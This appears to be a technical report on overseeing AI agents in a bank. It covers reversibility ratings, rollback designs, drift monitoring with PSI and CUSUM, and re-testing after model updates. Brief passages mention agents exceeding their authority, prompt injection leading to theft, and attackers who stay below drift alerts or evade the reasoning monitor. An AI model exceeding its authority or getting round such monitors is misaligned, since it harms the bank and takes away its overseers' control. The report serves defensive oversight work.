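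Even closing a browser tab has no fixed reversibility class. In their tests, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Their system treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible, and the same default would suit a bank's inventory. The bank can lower the class only by documenting a reason, such as a confirmed backup, and it can never lower the class of an action that discloses information.

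### How well people and models judge reversibility

People often disagree when assigning these classes. In *From Interaction to Impact*, 16 trained annotators labelled recordings of actions in phone apps. The first two annotators agreed on an action's overall impact 95% of the time but on its reversibility only 55.5% of the time. Part of the gap probably comes from the labels, since the study used three levels of impact and five types of reversibility, some of which overlap.

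Waghmare and Sufi got a similar result when they rated the tools themselves. They drafted classes for 536 tools with help from AI, and Sufi reviewed a sample. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. Many of the differences were about whether outsiders might see the change and who could reverse it. This was a weak test, because Sufi is one of the authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. Even so, a class assigned by one person should get a second opinion.

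Tool developers often supply their own labels. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets them label a tool as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their classes, the result differed from their draft for 118 of 481 tools. The labels cannot show that an action is compensable, which is probably the most useful class for a bank.

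Language models can label actions much faster, but the published results are poor. For *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) had people label 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk, with high-risk meaning significant or irreversible consequences. The leading models they tested classified fewer than 60% of actions correctly and caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones. Training a small model on the data raised the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%. Newer models may well do better, but a bank needs a high standard. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a model that catches 95% of risky actions still misses one in 20.

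*Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) compares three risk ratings for each tool to catch some of these errors. Annotators, including language models, rate the tool from 1 to 5, taking reversibility into account, and a person reviews it if the ratings differ by two or more. Finding doubtful cases this way takes little effort, but the annotators see only the tool's name and description. They couldn't tell from the words "send payment" whether the money goes by ACH or over an instant network, so they might all agree on the wrong rating.

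### Giving agents an undo

Engineers can try to improve an action's reversibility as well as rate it. Zhai and colleagues argue that this requires changing the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the task. They argue that a better model or planner can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it.

One approach is to save checkpoints. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and working environment together, and keeps a record of earlier attempts so that the agent can learn from them. This works well for files in a sandbox, an isolated area where an agent can work without affecting anything else, but it can't undo a payment that another bank has received. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring a checkpoint may lead an agent to repeat actions in the outside world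 unless the system records which ones have already happened. If the bank restored the payment agent to a point just before a payment, the agent might send the money again.

For outside effects, engineers borrow the saga pattern from databases. They split a long task into steps and pair each with one that compensates for it. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensations for the first three in reverse order. But when several agents change the same records, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). The paper also describes rollback as the part of its design that current production systems are furthest from supporting.

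A third approach is to delay irreversible actions. In Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues' *Atomix* (2026), an agent that books a trip reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately because the system can cancel them, though sometimes for a fee. The system holds the confirmation email until all the bookings have succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

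Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks in which 30% of tool calls failed. It completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects, while most other recovery methods managed 0–7%. Restoring checkpoints did about as well, at 53%, or one task fewer out of 30. Delaying actions helped more in a separate test of emails, where Atomix blocked all 500 invalid messages and released all 500 valid ones. But Atomix can only hold actions that someone has correctly classified as irreversible. It also doesn't check whether a completed task makes sense, so a well-formed payment to the wrong supplier would still go out unless the bank added its own check.

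Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead check for a way back before the agent acts. Their system searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse the action and gives each step a score φ between 0 and 1. An exact inverse can score up to 1, an irreversible effect scores 0, and a compensating step scores

φ = w × (1 − loss),

where w is the confidence of the person who wrote the rule and "loss" is a weight for what the compensation leaves behind. The whole sequence takes the score of its weakest step, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. With full confidence and a loss weight of 0.10, a refund would score 0.90 and go through. An instant payment would score 0.

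The weakest-step rule prevents many harmless items from masking one dangerous item, as they can in a sum, but it doesn't account for repetition. A batch of 500 refunds scores the same 0.90 as a single refund, even though far more money is at stake.

Blocking actions can also make agents worse at their tasks. Kang and colleagues tested their system with six models on three kinds of simulated customer service, and the agents' average task score improved in only eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four of the six models did better, but the two strongest did worse. These scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the system prevented. Blocking every irreversible action would stop the payment agent from doing its job.

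Few agents have any of these protections. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for undoing outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer. A bank should therefore assume that it cannot undo an agent's actions until someone has tested a way to do so on the actual system.

### How often agents act irreversibly

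The largest published estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic had one of its Claude models classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that agents made through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach Claude. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figure has several limits. Claude judged each call from its immediate context, so it could miss steps that become irreversible only in combination. Anthropic could not tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. Its researchers could not read the underlying data because of privacy rules, though they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where restoring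 an earlier version is comparatively easy, and finance made up at most a few percent.

Misclassification alone would probably not change the finding that irreversible calls are rare. If Claude had missed half of them and raised no false alarms, the true share would still be only 1.6%. The more serious problem for a bank is that the figure is a share of calls and doesn't reflect how much money they move. Suppose the payment agent looks up 10,000 records a day and sends 50 payments. About 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, which is below Anthropic's average, but those calls can move $500,000.

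Counting tools instead of calls gives a very different number. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft list, 115 of the 536 tools (21%) were irreversible. Most of the others only read data, and among the 203 tools that change something, 57% were irreversible. The estimates by tool and by call are compatible because agents call read-only tools far more often than the rest.

Zhai and colleagues propose a ratio of this kind for a single agent, the share of its tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse. They designed it to predict how easily an agent can adapt when a user changes instructions mid-task, and it would measure risk poorly. The payment agent's ratio is 1/2, because only one of its two tools, the one that edits payee records, has an exact inverse. Adding ten read-only tools would raise the ratio to 11/12, but the agent could still send as much money as before. For a rating, the bank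 should count the irreversible actions an agent can take in a day and multiply that number by the most each one can cost.

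## Measuring drift from a behavioural baseline

Before an agent handles its first case, a bank can work out the agent's permissions and whether the bank can undo its actions. Behavioural drift is a measured change in what an agent does compared with its baseline, so the bank has to keep measuring it for as long as the agent runs. Continued measurement can also reduce losses, because the loss formula above depends on how many days pass before someone notices that an agent has gone wrong.

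### What goes into a baseline

A baseline is the recorded behaviour of an approved configuration on a fixed set of tasks or over a fixed period. For the refund agent, the bank would record the share of each kind of tool call, how often the agent refuses a request or escalates it to an employee, how many steps it takes per case and in what order, and how large its refunds are. *Agent Risk Management*, an essay on governing agents in large organisations, adds policy breaches, near misses, customer complaints and the number of times staff override the agent. The bank needs these outcomes because tool-call shares can't show whether the agent was right to make the calls.

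A baseline built from a fixed set of tasks allows a clean comparison because the agent faces the same cases each time, but it contains only the cases someone thought to include. A baseline taken from a period of live work covers real customers, but an unusual month can distort it. A bank would do well to keep both baselines.

An agent may act differently each time it gets the same task, so a baseline needs more than one run per task. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on two models to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. It excluded refusals, but a bank should count them, because a rise in refusals is one of the changes it wants to find.

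*Recursive Governance* recommends at least 500 recorded runs for an agent in the highest-risk tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the lowest. Even 500 runs can miss rare behaviour, since an agent that breaks a policy once in 1,000 runs on average has a 61% chance of showing no breach in the baseline. The paper also recommends that the tasks include edge cases and attacks, and that validators read at least 10% of the runs and confirm that the agent's reasoning was acceptable. If validators skip this review, the bank may record a badly behaved agent as its standard and treat any later improvement as a fault.

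The bank should also keep the original baseline for as long as the configuration stays the same. Suppose it compares each month only with the month before, and the agent's refund share grows by a tenth every month. Each comparison will look harmless, but in a year the share will go from 8% to 25%.

### Drift in inputs, behaviour and results

An agent's inputs drift when it receives different cases, its behaviour drifts when it handles similar cases differently, and its results drift when losses, errors or complaints change.

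Inputs, behaviour and outcomes can each drift alone. If more customers write in Spanish and the agent treats them the same as everyone else, only the inputs have drifted. If the agent starts checking each account twice but credits the same refunds, only its behaviour has drifted. If customers withdraw refunds faster, the bank will recover less of the money it credits by mistake, even though the cases and the agent's actions haven't changed.

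Drift in an agent's inputs can look like drift in its behaviour. Suppose the refund agent credits 80% of customers who complain of a duplicate charge and nobody else. If a fault in the card system raises these complaints from 10% to 20% of cases, refunds will rise from 8% to 16% of cases, although the agent has not changed. To find out which has drifted, the bank can compare refund rates within each type of complaint, or rerun the original test tasks in a copy of the system where no real money moves.

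Totals can also hide drift. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in credit scoring, where one group of applicants can become riskier while another becomes safer, leaving the average unchanged. The refund agent could likewise become more generous to customers who use the app and stricter with those who write letters. *Recursive Governance* gives a harder case, in which an agent still approves 73% of credit applications but for different reasons. A monitor that counts only approvals would miss this change, which an attacker might be able to exploit.

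A change in how calls are logged can also look like drift. If a software update causes every account look-up to be logged as two calls, the agent's shares will change even though its behaviour has not.

### The Population Stability Index

Banks already have a standard measure of drift for credit models. The Population Stability Index (PSI) compares the shares of borrowers in each category, such as each band of credit scores, between two periods:

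PSI = Σ (c − b) × ln(c / b),

where b is a category's share in the baseline, c is its current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. When a share falls, both factors are negative, so every category adds either zero or a positive amount.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name "population stability index" (PSI) and its customary thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 requires investigation, and a value above 0.25 may require the bank to rebuild the model. Lewis didn't derive these thresholds from any particular size of change or level of confidence. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that banks use them without reference to how often they would raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

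For an agent, the categories can be kinds of tool call. Suppose the refund agent's shares change as follows.

| Tool call | Baseline share (b) | Current share (c) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an account | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| Draft a reply | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Credit a refund | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.081 |
| Escalate to an employee | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.097 |

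The total is just below the first threshold, so by the usual rule the bank would do nothing. But the refund share has more than doubled. If the agent makes 2,500 tool calls a day and its average refund is $50, it has gone from 200 refunds a day worth $10,000 to 450 worth $22,500. The permission limits wouldn't stop this either, because 450 is still below the cap of 500 refunds a day.

The index misses the change because its formula treats all categories alike, whatever they cost. Moving ten percentage points from reading to refunds costs the bank far more than moving them from reading to drafting. The logging fault described above would cost the bank nothing, yet it would produce almost as high a PSI, about 0.086.

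Sample size causes further trouble. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers in ten equal categories and found that the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of them, even though the underlying population had not changed. A bank that checked a new agent after 50 tool calls could get false alarms in the same way. With 2,500 calls a day, the opposite happens. If the refund agent had not changed, chance alone would push its PSI above about 0.003 on only one day in 20. The actual value is about 30 times that. (This treats the calls as independent, which calls within one case are not, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.)

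But a bank can't simply switch to a test of statistical significance, because in a large enough sample even trivial changes are significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers whose split between men and women goes from 50–50 to 50.5–49.5. The change is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.15%, but hardly any banker would consider it important.

The formula also fails if an action is missing from either period, because the PSI is then infinite. The version that Potgieter and colleagues give avoids part of this problem by leaving out any category that is empty in the current period, so if the refund agent stopped escalating cases altogether, the change in escalations would add nothing to the sum. A separate alert for any action that disappears or appears for the first time would be safer.

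Counting calls does not detect changes in their contents. The agent could raise its average refund from $50 to $150 without changing any share in the table. The bank can detect this by sorting refunds into value bands and calculating a PSI for the bands. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how an agent's memory can alter its tool calls, compares the value of every parameter with its values in five baseline runs. Five runs would be too few for rare behaviour, but checking every parameter suits a payment agent, because the account number matters as much as the number of payments.

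### Catching the rise in refunds

One remedy is to weight each category by its consequences. Applying the tool-score weights from *Recursive Governance* to the contributions in the table, and counting refunds as irreversible, gives

0.5 × 0.015 + 5.0 × 0.081 = 0.41.

If refunds count as reversible, with a weight of 2.5, the result is 0.21. Both results are well above the plain PSI. However, the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25 no longer apply, because any weight above 1 inflates the index. The bank would have to calculate the weighted index for past weeks when nothing went wrong and set its threshold above those values.

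Another option is to look at the largest relative change in any category,

max |c − b| / b.

For refunds, the relative change is 0.10 / 0.08 = 1.25. The next largest, for reading, is 0.14. The bank chooses its own limit, and du Pisanie and colleagues advise a lower one where a failure would be more serious. A limit of 0.5 would catch the change in refunds, but small categories trigger it too readily. In a sample of 100 calls, the bank would expect two escalations, so one more would be a relative change of 0.5.

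du Pisanie and colleagues also propose a measure based on effect sizes, which does not depend on sample size. It gives 0.18 for the refund agent, above their suggested limit of 0.1, but for the wrong reason. The measure gives common categories more weight, so most of the 0.18 comes from the fall in reading. If the extra refunds had replaced drafts instead, the result would have been 0.08, and the bank would have had no warning.

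The simplest solution is a separate limit on refunds, such as an alert when they exceed 12% of a day's calls. Random variation would almost never raise the share from 8% to 12% in 2,500 calls, and everyone at the bank can understand the rule. It makes sense to set such a limit for each action that moves money or discloses information and to use the PSI as a general check on everything else.

### Slow drift and false alarms

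A daily limit works well for sudden jumps, but an agent whose refund share settles at 9.5% would never reach it. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method finds smaller changes by adding them up from day to day. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control, and an ISO standard, *Control charts* (2021), covers its use for measurements and counts.

The bank first needs the baseline average and standard deviation, which measures how much the daily figure usually varies. Each day it calculates y, the number of standard deviations by which the refund share is above average, and updates a running total:

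C = max(0, previous C + y − k).

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating. It is usually half the size of the change the bank wants to detect, so k would be 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. The total can't go below zero, so a run of quiet days can't offset a later rise. When C passes a threshold h, the bank investigates.

Suppose the refund share averages 8% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the bank sets h at 5.

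| Day | Refund share | y | y − k | Running total C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 8.2% | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.1% | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 9.4% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 9.7% | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 9.8% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes on day 7, although no single day stands out. To catch a fall in refunds or escalations as well, the bank would keep a second running total for deviations below the baseline.

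Lowering the threshold reveals drift sooner but causes more false alarms. *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for the SAS statistical software, tabulates the averages for a one-directional CUSUM with k at 0.5. With one observation a day, they are as follows:

| Threshold h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
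| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 |

Raising the threshold h from 4 to 6 delays detection by four days and makes false alarms nearly eight times rarer. For the refund agent, a shift of one standard deviation means 25 extra refunds a day, or $1,250, so the four days would cost about $5,000 before any recovery. A large bank may find that acceptable. With 100 agents and ten CUSUMs for each, a threshold of 5 would produce about one false alarm every day, and staff who repeatedly find nothing wrong will stop checking the alarms carefully.

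A fixed limit at three standard deviations is much slower than a CUSUM to detect small changes. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, the fixed limit takes 44 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a CUSUM with fewer false alarms takes about ten. For a shift of three standard deviations, the fixed limit is slightly faster, at 2.0 observations against 2.6. The chapter notes that many people run both for this reason. It also describes restarting the total at h/2 instead of zero to watch more closely after a repair. If the bank does this, a two-sided CUSUM needs only 6.4 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and false alarms become only slightly more common.

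These averages are for daily figures that are normally distributed and independent of one another. Refund figures probably won't meet these conditions, since complaints rise after holidays and bunch together after a system fault. A bank should therefore test its thresholds on its own past data.

There is some evidence that CUSUM helps with language models. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used it to find the point where a model starts to make things up, and compared detectors fairly by setting them all to the same false-alarm rate. Accumulating evidence with CUSUM cut the delay by 4.5 tokens (pieces of words) compared with a fixed threshold on the same score, but switching to a better score had already cut it by 12.9. For agents too, choosing the right measure may matter more than the choice of alarm.

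Even a good CUSUM would be too slow to stop a burst of payments from the payment agent, so the bank still needs the hourly limit described earlier. Drift measures suit slower changes, such as a gradual rise in payments to new suppliers.

### What studies have found

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses a simulation to give the most detailed account of gradual drift in agents. It proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures, including how similar an agent's answers are over time, which tools it uses and in what order, how well agents cooperate, and how often people have to intervene. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning perfect stability. The index is their weighted average over a window of the latest 50 interactions, and Rath treats an agent as drifting if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

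Rath simulated 847 multi-agent workflows in office automation, financial analysis and compliance, and used the first 20 interactions of each as its baseline. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. By 500 interactions, drift had appeared in 53.2% of the financial workflows and 31.8% of the office automation workflows. Workflows with a low index completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

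These numbers follow from how Rath modelled the agents, though they would be alarming if they came from real ones. A quarter of the workflows had fallen below 0.85 by interaction 52, when the first 50-interaction window had barely filled. This suggests that the simulation has rapid drift built in, or that the index reacts to ordinary variation around a very small baseline. Some of the comparison is also circular. Workflows with a low index needed three times as many human interventions, but the intervention rate is part of the index. The list of 12 measures is still useful to a bank deciding what to record.

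*Recursive Governance* also tested its drift monitor on synthetic data. The monitor converts an agent's written reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then compares the average for recent runs with the average for the baseline:

D = 1 − cosine similarity,

so D is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction. Among 17 simulated agents, the monitor flagged all seven that had artificial drift and none of the ten that did not. The test was easy, because the drift was large enough to put D at 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold. The paper also concedes that the reasoning a model writes down does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

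One common way to set the alarm threshold is to split the baseline runs in half and measure how much the halves differ. With 500 baseline runs and only 100 recent ones, this made the threshold so tight that about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest-risk tier set off the alarm, when the target was 5%. Drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the baseline, to match the sizes in use, fixed the problem. A bank could make the same mistake with any of the measures above.

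*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) compared three configurations of an agent over 6,000 runs. Behaviour in the two modified configurations differed from the baseline by an average of 5.3% and 5.1%. It barely changed on most tasks but changed a lot on a few. All three configurations had success rates between 74.4% and 74.7%, so a bank that watched only results would have missed these differences. However, the study only compares configurations and doesn't show that an agent drifts when left alone.

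None of these studies followed a deployed agent for months, so a bank can't use them to estimate how fast its own agents will drift. It will have to get that rate from its own logs. The studies are more useful for designing a monitor.

### Why drift is different from harm

An agent can drift towards safer behaviour. Suppose the refund agent's escalations rise from 2% to 12% of its calls, while reading falls from 70% to 60%. The agent is passing more decisions to employees, yet the PSI is 0.195, twice the value for the surge in refunds. The bank should still investigate, because the extra cases may overwhelm staff or the agent may be struggling with a new type of complaint. But if the rating treated every rise in the PSI as a rise in risk, it would penalise the agent for being careful.

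An agent can also be dangerous without drifting. If the payment agent was vulnerable to prompt injection on the day the bank approved it, it can behave perfectly for a year and then send $500,000 to a thief. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" differently, to mean that an agent exceeds its authority during a single task. It collects 648 cases in which this happened in at least two of eight test runs. The benchmark deliberately selects such cases, so it doesn't show how common they are. An agent that oversteps in two of eight runs when the bank records the baseline, and does the same a year later, has not drifted from that baseline.

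An attacker who knows the alert threshold can also stay below it. With an alert at 12% of 2,500 calls, a fraudster could extract up to 100 extra refunds a day without triggering it, though a CUSUM would catch this within a few days. *Recursive Governance* lists the same weakness among its open problems, since someone who knew the baseline could design inputs that keep D below the threshold.

For these reasons, an alarm should start an investigation, and the bank should decide beforehand what else it triggers. *Agent Risk Management* recommends settling who gets the alert, what the bank pauses and which permissions it withdraws. In *Recursive Governance*, a person reviews recent runs if D is up to 1.5 times the threshold, and the bank suspends the agent if D is higher or the alarm persists. Reviewing first suits the refund agent, because the bank can recover most wrong refunds during the review.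 The payment agent could lose $450,000 during a one-day review, so it would be better to suspend payments before investigating.

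## Testing an agent again after an update

Drift monitoring reveals a change only after the agent has begun to treat real customers differently. If a bank knows about an update in advance, it can test the new configuration first and decide whether the old rating still applies.

### What can change

Any part of an agent's configuration can change, and the bank controls only some of them. The supplier may replace the language model. An employee may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the agent receives with every case. A developer may rewrite a tool's description, which the agent reads when choosing a tool, or its interface, the format in which the tool accepts requests and returns results. An administrator may widen or narrow a permission. The documents the agent retrieves change whenever someone revises a policy, and the agent's memory can change with every case.

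Changing a model's settings can also change how an agent behaves. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) measured the effect of raising a model's reasoning effort, which controls how much work it puts into a problem. A coding agent built on GPT-5.5 took 24.2 actions per task at medium effort and 43.4 at extra-high effort. An inventory that recorded only the model's name would not show this change in settings.

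Suppliers also change the systems around a model, such as a safety filter or the rule that decides which model answers a request. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that governance frameworks mostly cover the model, although many changes happen in these surrounding systems. It calls a change silent if it materially affects the behaviour users see and the supplier doesn't disclose it.

### Pinned versions and silent changes

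A bank can protect itself from many updates by pinning a version, which means naming one exact release of the model in every request instead of a general name that points to the newest release. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends logging the model's identifier with every decision. If the refund agent makes a mistake, the bank can then tell which version it was using.

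Pinning a model version only postpones an update, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. The bank has to finish its re-test before the retirement date, so it should ask for a notice period in the contract. It also needs a plan in case the agent fails with the replacement model. Since the three invented agents share one model, retiring it would require three re-tests by the same deadline.

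The bank also has to trust that a pinned version stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where suppliers serve their models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent requests containing only the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities each model gave for the first token of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year.

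The risk seems to depend on the supplier. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and hosting companies rent out. At the average rate, OpenAI's 19 endpoints would have had about six changes, but they had none. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Two hosting companies told Chauvin and colleagues that they couldn't share details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this problem, because the version changes only when the bank changes it.

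This kind of check costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, so a bank has little reason to skip it where the supplier reports probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on one large marketplace reported them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes another cheap method, which needs no access to the model itself, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints. Neither method shows whether a change matters for refunds, and a one-letter request would probably miss a new filter that acts only on financial questions.

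Banks that buy a complete agent from a vendor may know even less. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, warn that such banks often can't see when the vendor updates the model or how the agent's memory works.

### How much a new model can change

The best-known early evidence comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, which the March version followed. The June version's answers averaged four characters, and it called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 49.6% to 76.2%. The study shows that a prompt written for one version can stop working on the next, but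 it is not evidence of a silent change, because it compared two named versions.

Models have improved greatly since then, but updates still break individual cases. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade how well a passage answers a search query, using the same prompts each time, and compared the results with human grades. With the simpler of two prompts, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0% of all grades from right to wrong. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash did so for only 2.3%. (Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the previously correct grades, but it fits their overall scores only as a share of all grades.)

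Even an update that helps on average can make some correct results wrong. Llama 3.1 matched the human grades far more often than Llama 3, yet 6.7% of grades went from right to wrong. Moving back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would have made 21.8% of grades go from right to wrong, so a bank that returns to an older model to save money should test that change as well.

The share of grades an update broke also depended on the prompt. With a more structured prompt, the update to GPT-5 Mini broke 11.5% of grades instead of 28.0%. But an update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash broke more grades with the structured prompt (11.5%) than with the simple one (4.8%). The same new model could therefore affect the drafting, refund and payment agents quite differently, so the bank can't test just one of them.

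Predicting which cases an update will break would save the bank work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a way to do this in six updates of small open-weight models, all of which raised average accuracy. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions. On code and harder mathematics, measures of how far the two versions disagreed helped more often, but nothing worked everywhere. Sheng and Lu did not test agents, where prediction is probably harder because one changed step can alter all the later ones. For now, the bank should rerun all its cases.

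Newer models can also do worse than older ones inside an agent. *CompAgent* (2025) tested several models in an agent that checks images against content rules. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the newer Sonnet 4 and 0.74 for Opus 4, apparently because the newer models missed more violations.

When a provider retires a model, a bank might also consider a cheaper one from the same family. According to *Act or Escalate?* (2026), the thresholds at which GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini pass a decision to a person differ by 38 percentage points. If the refund agent's threshold moved that far, it might refer far fewer doubtful cases to employees.

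An agent's success rate can stay the same despite such changes. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of coding agents that used the same software but different models and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked, such as the number of actions and how often they ran tests. When they split one agent's runs into halves, the halves differed this much only 6.4% of the time. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average number of actions per task fell from 24.4 to 12.8. A refund agent that takes half as many steps may be more efficient, or it may have stopped checking whether the customer already has a refund. A re-test should therefore record the agent's steps as well as its results.

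### Replaying the same cases

The bank first saves the old model version, prompts, tool descriptions and permissions, along with copies of the documents and memory. It should then test one change at a time where it can. If someone edits the prompt in the same week as the model changes, the bank won't know which change caused a new failure.

Next, it runs the same cases on the old and new configurations. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, fixed set of cases that covers the main tasks and past failures. The test checks whether the new version breaks a rule, for example by leaking data or agreeing to something it used to refuse. The wording can differ from the old version's. For the refund agent, a case might pass if the agent credits the right amount to the right account, or escalates when it should.

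The agent needs answers from its tools during the test, but it must not move real money. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes replaying past cases with the tool results that the bank recorded, so that the new model receives the same information as the old one. This fails if the new model looks up an account that the old one didn't, because the recording contains no result for it. For those cases, the bank needs a working copy of its systems with test data.

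*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets the tester choose which steps to replay and which to run live. In one of its six simulated incidents, an agent mistakes an order number for the amount of a refund. Chawla and Koul replay the faulty request but run the repaired refund tool live to see whether its new cap blocks the payment. If they replayed the tool's old response too, the test would show a bad refund even if the repair worked.

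Chawla and Koul also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools across all six incidents. The mixed replay caught 51 of them and a full replay caught none. Most of the other 141 could not have affected the recorded case, and none let the unsafe action through. To test a new model, the bank would run the model live and replay the customer's messages. They used a simulated model, so their results don't show how well the method works for testing a new one.

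The test should include a copy of the agent's memory, because a bank that tested the new model with an empty memory would miss problems caused by the old model's history. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through series of shopping, travel and search tasks. The new model tended to copy habits from the old one's history, and a strong model that inherited a weaker model's history usually did worse than when it handled the whole series itself. Replacing the history with a summary reduced the copying and raised one strong model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9, which was still below its score with its own history.

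As with the baseline, each case needs several runs on each configuration. If the new version mishandles a case one time in five, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time and five runs 33% of the time. The bank should decide beforehand how to combine the runs into one result. For instance, a case might fail if any of the five runs credits the wrong customer, or if at least three get the amount slightly wrong.

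### Comparing results case by case

Suppose the bank tests 400 cases on the refund agent's old and new configurations and gets these results.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 376 | 14 | 390 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

Failures have doubled from 10 to 20. To judge whether this could be chance, the bank can use McNemar's exact test, which grew out of a 1947 paper by the statistician of that name. The test uses only the 18 cases whose result changed. If the update made the agent neither better nor worse overall, each of these would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 14 or more heads in 18 tosses is

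[C(18,14) + C(18,15) + C(18,16) + C(18,17) + C(18,18)] / 2¹⁸ = 4,048 / 262,144 = 0.015,

where C(18,14) is the number of ways to choose 14 cases out of 18. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses this two-sided version. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the one-sided value, here 0.015, because it tests only whether a model has got worse. Either is reasonable if the bank chooses before it sees the results.

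Kübler and colleagues also explain why the bank should compare the two versions case by case. Both versions tend to find the same cases difficult, so treating their results as unrelated samples overstates how much of the difference could be due to chance. A standard test comparing 10 failures in 400 cases with 20 in another 400 would give a p-value of about 0.06, so a bank using the common 5% limit would miss the change.

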